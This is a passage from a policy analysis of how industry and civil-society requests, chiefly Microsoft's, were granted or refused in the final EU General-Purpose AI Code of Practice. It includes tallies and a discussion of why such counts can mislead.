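In its summary of a longer feedback paper, BEUC made two main points about the third draft, one on transparency and one on the list of systemic risks. It accepted that the Act limited what the Code could require, but thought the law left "ample margin" for stronger consumer protection.

Companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights, public health and society as a whole, but the mandatory list of systemic risks did not grow. The public got less transparency than the third draft had offered. The chairs also weakened the provision on keeping documentation for ten years, the only one BEUC had praised in its summary.

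Among organisations concerned with safety, the Ada Lovelace Institute took the clearest positions before the text was final, though in a public statement rather than an itemised submission. It wanted to make it hard for companies to exempt themselves from external assessment, and it criticised the narrower range of risks. The final text partly addresses both points. The Institute also criticised the weaker whistleblower protection, which the chairs then weakened further.

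In its fourth point, the institute hoped for stronger early information-sharing with the AI Office. This probably conflicted with Microsoft's request to remove the assessment of unfinished models. Microsoft argued that the assessment would make a company describe a model's risks before it had finished training the model and run the most informative tests. The chairs removed the assessment, so their decision counts as granting Microsoft's request and refusing the institute's.

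Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes safety guidance for developers, was much more satisfied. It had taken part in all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published just before the duties began to apply in August 2025, it said the final Code reflected "most of our recommendations". It welcomed the documentation form, the wider range of risks, external evaluations and incident reporting.

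This is the organisation's own assessment, and advocacy groups have reason to say their work succeeded. "Most" also covers several rounds of comments, so it may include requests that the chairs had granted before March. Partnership on AI also asked for later versions to include stronger legal protection for evaluators, more detail on what companies should publish and when, and more guidance on identifying systemic risks.

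| Organisation | Basis of the count | Granted | Partly | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 16 requests in its April paper | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| BEUC | 2 main points in its summary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 4 points in its public statement | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Partnership on AI | Its own judgement of the final text | "Most" | Not stated | Not stated |

Microsoft is the only organisation in the table with a request that counts as fully granted, apart from Partnership on AI, which reports its own success. This is weak evidence that Microsoft did better than the others, because a narrow request, such as a limit on languages, is easy to grant in full. A request for "more transparency" is so broad that almost any result will count as partial success or failure.

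### Why the totals mislead

The totals depend on how requests are divided and weighted. Two other ways of counting Microsoft's requests, neither obviously wrong, change the share granted in full. Treating its five complaints about the documentation form as one partly granted request shortens its list to 12 and raises the share from 19% to 25%. Counting external assessment five times as much as any other request, because it takes companies so much time and money, lowers it from 19% to 15%.

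The count also depends on its starting date. The third draft had already largely met Microsoft's February requests on engineering hours and six-monthly reports, so Microsoft did not repeat them in April. BEUC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, were partly trying to recover or protect provisions from earlier drafts. Counting from March omits much of what Microsoft had already gained and makes a partial return to an earlier text look like progress for its opponents.

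When the chairs refused one of Microsoft's requests, the company's duty usually stayed about the same as in the third draft. Exceptions included access for outside evaluators, where the final text dropped an instruction to grant only the lowest sufficient level. But when the chairs refused the Ada Lovelace Institute's requests on whistleblowers and early information, the final text ended up further from what the institute wanted than the third draft had been.

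Several groups can also claim credit for the same change. BEUC, CAIDP, CDT and the former negotiators who signed *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) all wanted a better list of systemic risks. CDT, for example, complained that the third draft left out environmental risks, and the final text names the environment among the risks companies should consider.

Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI presented similar concerns to the working groups several times. According to its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI wanted the safety chapter to reflect the Act's emphasis on health, safety and fundamental rights, which emerging best practice in AI safety often neglected. Counting the wider duty to consider fundamental rights as a success for each of these groups would make one decision by the chairs appear as five successes in the totals.

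A granted request may also match what the chairs already wanted. Partnership on AI's remaining requests were for regular updates to the Code and a better threshold for deciding which models carry systemic risk. The safety chairs asked the Commission for both in the joint statement they published with the final text. If the chairs could have settled these matters themselves, Partnership on AI would probably have counted two more successes without having persuaded anyone.

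### Leaving out shared and expected changes

Other organisations are known to have shared at least three of Microsoft's 16 requests:

- **Simpler rules:** CCIA wanted a clear, practical and proportionate text, as the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* explains. eco's *POSITIONPAPER on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the German internet industry association, likewise calls for practical and legally sound regulation. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* asks the AI Office to simplify compliance further for small companies, which had lost many of their concessions on copyright in the third draft.
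- **Optional external assessment:** CCIA had opposed mandatory outside assessments since the first draft, and a Google executive had also criticised them.
- **Opt-outs:** Google had asked for looser rules in February, although it is unclear whether Microsoft wanted the same thing.

The chairs had also signalled two of the three changes that Microsoft got in full. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that the text was not yet as clear and coherent as they expected the final version to be, and simplification was already one of their main aims. They had also said they would probably streamline the rules on assessing unfinished models.

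| Requests included | Total | Granted | Partly | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Microsoft's | 16 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Without those that others are known to have shared | 13 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Also without changes the chairs had signalled | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Leaving out the shared requests hardly changes the result, since Microsoft still got at least part of what it wanted on about 60% of the rest. But this recount probably still includes some requests that others also made. The AI Office received well over a hundred general comment forms on the third draft, and most of them are not public. Other providers may also have used the unpublished forms to ask for ranges instead of exact figures, or to complain about near misses.

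Leaving out the changes that the chairs had signalled makes more difference, because only the deletion of the rule on languages remains as a complete success. Microsoft plausibly caused this deletion, since it asked for a looser rule before the chairs finished the text and no other known submission did. But the chairs cut a lot of detail from the safety chapter in the final round, and they may have dropped the rule as part of that. They also deleted the rule when Microsoft had only asked them to loosen it, which fits a general effort to shorten the text at least as well as a concession to one company.
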